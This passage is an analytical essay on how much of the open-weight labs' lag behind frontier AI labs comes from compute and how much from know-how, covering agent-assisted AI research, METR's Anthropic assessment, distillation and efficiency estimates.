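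Monitoring a training run is close to the earlier example of tacit knowledge, an engineer's sense of when a loss curve looks wrong. A 79% success rate suggests that a good part of this skill can be learned from text and logs, without years on call. Agents may also be acquiring some team knowledge. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents are doing more monitoring and troubleshooting of research runs, so it may matter less whether a newcomer knows which colleague to ask.

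But an average over many checks gives a routine alert the same weight as a failing run. Meta's engineers restarted the OPT-175B training run by hand at least 35 times. An agent with a 21% error rate would have gotten about seven of those decisions wrong, and one bad choice of checkpoint can waste days. The monitoring figure is also little evidence of how well an agent would make the rarer decision to abandon a run.

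Writing inference code takes a different kind of skill, and agents are still poor at it. The code matters for training as well as for serving customers, as the reinforcement learning runs that collapsed in 2025 showed. Engineers who write it well are therefore still hard to replace.

Agents were also weak at choosing what to work on. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An insight from an agent's session is written down from the start instead of beginning as one person's hunch, so the lab can store it and search for it later.

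### METR's estimate for Anthropic

OpenAI's figures describe its own work and have no comparison group. An outside group, METR, studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

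METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

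METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If so, progress without that help would have been roughly 1.2 times the old rate. But this was a judgement rather than an experimental result, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

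From its interviews, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". The Rundown AI cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

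These results make it harder to separate compute from know-how as explanations of the open-weight lag. Agents may make a lab more efficient without using more training compute, which looks like a gain in know-how. But running thousands of agents also takes chips, so a lab with more compute can gain more efficiency this way.

### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

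A competitor could use these even though none of them is a training recipe. If it knew where Anthropic's research gets stuck, it could avoid spending money there, and an estimate of algorithmic progress would show how much it could gain from better methods. The redactions are therefore fair evidence that Anthropic thinks its withheld knowledge could save a competitor months, but they don't reliably show how many. A company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to guard its internal data, and METR says much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by people who saw it.

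### What an open-weight lab can get from agents on sale

Publicly available agents are improving too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested such models on skills relevant to AI research and conclude that these skills are also getting harder to measure. A new lab can now have an agent watch its first large training run, explain a published stability fix or find out why a job crashed, which in 2022 it would have needed to hire someone to do.

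How much this helps depends on how far an agent can get before it stalls. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares easy improvements to low-hanging fruit. On a loose reading of the evidence, it estimates that agents in March 2026 could advance the best known result on an optimisation problem by about a month of professional effort before they needed a stronger model or better supporting software. Adding more agents helped less than adding more people would have.

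If that is right, agents help followers more than leaders with this kind of work, because a frontier lab has probably already made most of the easy improvements to its training software and a newcomer has not. In Cottier's formula for copying GPT-3, inexperience made a small team's compute bill about four times as large, at $8.6 million. An agent that supplied all the missing skill would have cut the bill to about $2 million. The team would still have needed the chips, and agents don't reduce the higher price of renting them.

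Research without a clear score is harder for agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents still struggled with such research, though the sample was small and the researchers call their findings tentative. The researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, so they recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) is more optimistic about the same abilities. It relies on the overall trend across many benchmarks more than on any single one, and suggests that models may become creative enough to replace human researchers at finding new directions.

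Using agents as heavily as OpenAI does is also expensive. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. Over a year of 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, three to six times what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher. OpenAI pays only its own running costs, while a customer pays the list price. An open-weight lab can run its own model instead, but then its agents will also be some months behind.

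### Why private agents could widen the gap

The Rundown AI points out that a frontier lab can use a new model for its own research before selling it. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training when Cloutier and colleagues suppose, the company had nearly four months to use it before the public got Claude Fable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

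Internal records may be worth as much as the head start. A senior researcher remembers some failed experiments, but an agent can search the records of thousands before proposing a new one, if the lab kept them in a usable form. A rival that buys the same agent doesn't get those records. The number of records is also growing. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI also had more compute by then, so agents may not be the reason for the increase.

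To see how a private speed-up would change the lag, suppose the leader and the follower both gain 14 ECI points a year and the follower is 8 points behind, or about seven months. The leader then speeds up by METR's factor of 1.9, to 26.6 points a year.

| After one year | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up | 21 | 9 |
| Both speed up equally | 8 | 4 |

In the first case, the gap in points grows much faster than the lag in months. In the second, the follower seems to be catching up when measured in months, but the gap in points has not narrowed. This effect could explain some of the shrinkage in closing times that Cloutier and colleagues found.

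Raschka's figures for late 2026 don't yet show the gap clearly widening, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The effects of public and private agents may be cancelling each other out, or it may be too early to tell. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, even a few months of exclusive access to the best agents would matter far more than it does now.

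### Turning an expert's habits into written rules

Agents would carry more know-how if labs could extract what their best engineers know but cannot explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tried this with mathematics tutors. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 short exchanges in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to work out the steps in the experts' thinking and write them down as a guide. They compared this guide with a three-step one that an earlier team had built by interviewing four expert tutors.

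They then recruited people with no experience tutoring mathematics, gave each person one of the guides or none, and asked them to reply to new mistakes. The results include 85 to 99 people per group.

| Guide the novices received | Average points behind the experts, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 0.43 |
| Written by the model without seeing the exchanges | 0.48 |
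| Written by the model from the exchanges | −0.09 |

The model's guide beat the experts' own account only when the model was shown what the experts did. Cho and colleagues' result is encouraging for a lab with years of logs because it suggests that a model can sometimes infer useful rules from engineers' actions alone, and logs rarely include their reasons.

The replies were mainly more caring, and not significantly more useful than those written with the experts' guide. The model had made acknowledging the pupil's effort a separate step, while the experts had listed encouragement as one option among many. A language model did much of the scoring, though experienced tutors rated a sample as a check.

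Training a large model is very different from tutoring. A reader can judge a tutor's single-message reply at once, but an engineer who lowers the learning rate may not know for days whether it helped, and nobody reruns the job to see what a novice would have done. Serious failures of very large runs are also rare, so a lab may have a few dozen good examples, while Cho and colleagues had hundreds. The method looks most promising for frequent decisions with quick results, such as triaging alerts, but agents are already fairly good at those.

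Where it does work, it turns tacit knowledge into a document. The lab then loses less when the expert leaves, but a thief can steal the whole document or a careless employee can leak it.

### Researchers who expect to lose their edge

Axios reports that some researchers think they have a shrinking amount of time to earn a premium for their expertise before AI takes over more of the work of building models. One of the people OpenAI interviewed expressed "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. Lilian Weng's reported new job at OpenAI is to work on AI that improves its successors. Researchers who expect their know-how to lose value have good reason to sell it now, which could be one reason they change jobs so often.

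Automation may also make it harder for beginners to acquire that know-how. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and reaches that expert's level of skill. When machines take over routine tasks, output rises at first. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so more novices learn from weaker experts, and growth can slow even if just as many novices have jobs. The effect can reverse if automation lets the best experts run more projects and take on more novices.

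Ide's model is theoretical and uses no data from AI labs. If it does apply to them, it matters a good deal for Chinese labs, because they rely on students who learn by doing core work beside experienced colleagues. Having agents monitor runs may save those students tedious night work, but it may also give them fewer chances to learn what a failing run looks like.

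## Estimates of how much of the lag know-how explains

Nobody has directly measured how much of the lag comes from missing know-how, because outsiders can't see what the frontier labs know. Researchers have instead estimated how far a lab can make up for a shortage of compute, or compared how well different companies use the compute they have. Most of these estimates point to compute as the main cause, but know-how could explain more of the lag than they first suggest.

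### Epoch's argument from a tenfold compute gap

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether Chinese and open-weight labs could compete with rivals that had about ten times their compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. Ho puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at over ten times the combined total for MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu).

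A lab with less compute can try to use it more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Ho's argument depends on whether each of these helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. If a new method doubles the efficiency of both, a tenfold gap between them remains tenfold.

Invention is the only one of the three that could take a follower past the leaders. A shortage of chips gives a lab good reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has found several. A frontier lab loses more money if a risky idea ruins a large run, so it may be more cautious. But labs need compute to test ideas at scale, and frontier labs have more of it and can pay more for talent. Ho notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and expects richer labs to keep inventing faster.

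Copying a method saves a follower the work of discovering it. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If true, a lab with plenty of compute and experienced staff needed very little time to copy the method, though Anthropic may already have been working on the same idea.

Ho gives several reasons why copying can't make up for a tenfold gap. A lab that learned a rival's methods on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival kept improving. Frontier labs also learn from others, by reading the open-weight labs' papers and hiring people from poorer labs and universities.

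Ho also cites an economic study of spillovers, the benefits that companies get from one another's research. It found that when other companies working on similar technology raise research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, a tenfold rise in others' spending would multiply the company's value by 1.6 to 2. Market value is a poor stand-in for training efficiency, as Ho concedes, so this is only weak evidence that spillovers are too small.

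Distillation favours followers more clearly, because only a lab that is behind has a rival's stronger model to learn from. Ho points to Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Distillation can require little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

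Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Ho therefore concludes that compute matters most for competing at the frontier. The essay doesn't estimate how many months of the current lag come from compute and how many from know-how.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai spend on experiments

If followers could learn everything they needed from the leaders, they could skip most experiments and spend nearly all their research compute on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for this pattern in the financial documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published before going public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the likely efficiency of the chips, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

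| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

MiniMax fits the prediction better than Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's. But about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the cost of Hailuo's experiments. They call the evidence inconclusive.

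The money that didn't go to final runs paid for experiments but also for synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Still, both Chinese companies were evidently spending a lot to learn things they couldn't get from a rival's paper or model.

The leader seems to experiment more than the followers, so heavy experimenting isn't a sign of inexperience. OpenAI's total research spending was about ten times its spending on final runs. That is twice the ratio Cottier assumed for a small team copying GPT-3, though Cottier's figure describes a single project and OpenAI's covers a whole year of research.

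The table also shows how much withheld knowledge could help a follower. If MiniMax and Z.ai had already known everything they learned from their other research compute, MiniMax could have made its final runs up to 4.4 times as large, and Z.ai up to 8.1 times. The actual gain would be smaller, because both would still need synthetic data and some tests of their own.

### Converting a compute gap into months

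Researchers often combine compute and know-how in a single quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a lab that adopts it doubles its effective compute.

Suppose an open-weight lab knows everything that the leader knows but has a tenth of the compute. It will reach each level of capability when its effective compute equals what the leader had some months earlier. The lag is therefore

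lag in months = 12 × log(handicap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The efficiency part is harder to pin down. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put it at about three- to fourfold a year. With the lower figure, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and the tenfold handicap gives

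12 × log(10) / log(15) = 10.2 months

Epoch estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026. At 15-fold growth a year, the leader's effective compute rises 15^(4/12) = 2.5-fold in that time. The open-weight labs therefore performed as if their handicap were 2.5-fold instead of tenfold, so something made up for the remaining factor of about four.

This agrees well with Ho's guess that distillation narrows the gap severalfold. It also seems to leave nothing for missing know-how to explain, because the compute gap alone predicts a lag more than twice as long as the real one. But the result depends heavily on the inputs, and the table below shows the effect of changing one at a time.

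| Change to the example | Lag predicted from compute alone | Handicap implied by the measured lag | Factor that something must have offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 months | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year | 11.1 months | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Effective compute grows 50-fold a year | 7.1 months | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Effective compute grows 250-fold a year | 5.0 months | 6.3 | 1.6 |
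| Compute handicap is fivefold | 7.1 months | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Compute handicap is twentyfold | 13.3 months | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| Measured lag is six months | 10.2 months | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Measured lag is nine months | 10.2 months | 7.6 | 1.3 |

The 50-fold and 250-fold rates are less extreme than they look. Ho's best guess for progress in algorithms and data, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Multiplying the best guess by the fivefold growth in compute gives 50-fold, and multiplying the top of the range by it gives 250-fold.

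MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a similarly high range of 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, tracked the smallest amount of compute that any model needed to reach a given score. The models that needed the least compute may have learned from stronger ones, so this rate probably includes some of the reduction in compute from copying and distillation. The calculation would then leave little to offset, because the growth rate already includes part of the offset.

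The six-month figure is Epoch's own estimate of the lag under a stricter definition of "level", and the nine-month figure comes from private tests. *How far behind are open models* compares the dates on which closed and open models first passed the same scores on 17 benchmarks. It finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty settings can make the models perform worse. If the private figure is right, the compute gap explains nearly the whole lag, and followers have offset very little of that gap.

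The size of the handicap depends on which compute one counts. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only about 15 times as much on final runs. The gap between individual models can be smaller still. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Judging by its published size and token count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about a seventh of GPT-5's total, though it came out eight months later.

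Total budgets therefore overstate the disadvantage in a single training run. But they may be a better measure of a lab's ability to discover new methods, since a lab that can afford more experiments should learn more.

### How know-how could still matter

Even with perfect inputs, the calculation gives only the net result of everything that helps or hinders a follower. If the follower also lacks know-how, the relationship becomes

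net handicap = compute handicap × know-how handicap / help from distillation and copying

In the main example, the net handicap is 2.5 and the compute handicap is 10. If distillation and copying help by a factor of four, there is no know-how handicap. If they help by a factor of eight, lack of know-how must make the follower use its compute about half as well as the leader. Both cases produce the same four-month lag.

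They have very different consequences, though. In the second case, an open-weight lab that learned everything the leader knew could cut its lag from four months to about one. Nobody has measured the help from distillation precisely enough to rule this out.

Distillation could then hide a real gap in know-how, as Zhu's warning at ByteDance suggests. The blogger thezvi suspected something similar in *On Kimi K3*, which calls the model "somewhat distilled" and puts it about six months behind, with its post-training closer to the frontier than its pretraining. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with distillation, because a rival's outputs are more useful for post-training than for pretraining.

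Unreleased models have a similar effect. Cloutier and colleagues suppose a delay of nearly four months for Anthropic's Mythos. Adding that to a measured lag of four months gives about eight, before subtracting the open-weight labs' own delays. The net handicap then rises to 6.1, and the factor that followers have offset falls to 1.6.

The formula also assumes that a method improves efficiency equally at every lab, which may be wrong. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. With 10¹⁵ operations of training, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and with thirty times as much compute it was 26 times as efficient. So two labs with identical know-how but very different compute budgets could differ fourfold in apparent training efficiency, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the lab with less compute lacked an unpublished method.

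These models were tiny, and the advantage may not keep growing at today's scale. But if it does, one can't divide the lag neatly into separate parts due to compute and know-how, because a lab needs compute to get the full benefit of its know-how.

### Looking for "secret sauce" in benchmark scores

A more direct approach is to ask whether some companies consistently get better models from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models that appeared between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

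log(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

where y is a model's score on the academic test MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing. The period term captures progress that the whole field shares, and the company term captures any lasting advantage of one developer. The remainder covers everything else about a particular model. Dividing a company's term by b and raising 10 to that power converts it into the equivalent amount of extra compute.

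The economists found clear differences between companies, which accounted for 14–18% of the variation in performance. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently as they did. The economists also found large differences within companies. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom. If a company had a reliable recipe, its own models would probably vary less.

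They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They got this figure by breaking down the scores of the best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best one at the end, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which alone was enough to explain the whole rise in scores.

That result is weaker evidence about the open-weight lag than it looks, because nearly any other advantage seems small when compute differs 5,000-fold. Rival labs at any one time differ in compute by closer to tenfold, so a four- or fivefold efficiency advantage would matter a great deal.

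The coefficients that Mertens and colleagues publish are consistent with an advantage of that size. They imply that OpenAI used compute about 4.6 times as efficiently as DeepSeek and 1.5 times as efficiently as Alibaba's Qwen team, but the estimate for OpenAI is so uncertain that it may have had no advantage. When the researchers looked only at the larger models from major developers, OpenAI's apparent advantage over DeepSeek hardly changed, while its apparent advantage over Qwen rose to about 24-fold.

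The results are uncertain partly because the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of compute for closed models such as GPT-4.5, although leaving those models out didn't change the general pattern. The "secret sauce" here also includes good datasets and access to a stronger model to learn from, as well as know-how. The researchers left out reasoning models, which depend on the reinforcement learning methods that the frontier labs now keep most secret.

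### What people close to the labs think

Two AI safety researchers who work outside the frontier labs guessed that access to everything an employee of one lab can learn was worth about as much as seeing public and semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early.

They were asking what would help someone make AI safer, and they considered details of alignment training the most valuable part of what insiders know. They ranked advances in algorithms and model design lowest, because these had rarely changed how researchers think about safety. A competitor trying to train a better model would probably rank those advances first. The figure is also a personal judgement, though it was close to the median view of the lab employees they had asked informally.

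The estimate isn't independent evidence about the lag either, because the researchers cited the small lag of open-weight models as a reason to think that labs have few important secrets. They also assumed a reader who already talks to frontier lab staff, which an engineer in Hangzhou may not be able to do.

Progress in algorithms and data over 2.5 months multiplies efficiency by roughly 1.3 if the yearly gain is threefold, and by roughly 1.6 if it is tenfold. In the main example above, a know-how handicap of 1.3 would add about one month to the lag, which is far less than a tenfold compute gap would add but still about a quarter of the four months that Epoch measured.

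Others have described secrets as far more valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs guarded their algorithmic secrets so badly that China could easily steal them and lose little time in the race. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against industrial espionage (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), so he had a reason to emphasise the secrets' value.

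A secret worth $100 million to a frontier lab can be worth far less to a follower. OpenAI spent 50 times that amount on research compute in 2024, so $100 million was 2% of its spending. A method that saved MiniMax 2% of its research compute would be worth less than $3 million. A method that takes only a few lines of code can also spread without theft, as MuonClip did when Moonshot published it.

In the same conversation, Amodei called export controls on chips the most important policy for American national security and described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of American labs. These remarks fit better with a lag that comes mostly from compute. But Amodei also suspected that people were trying to steal labs' secrets and might be succeeding. If they were, some of the know-how gap has already closed, and today's lag understates the advantage those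 secrets gave when only one lab had them.
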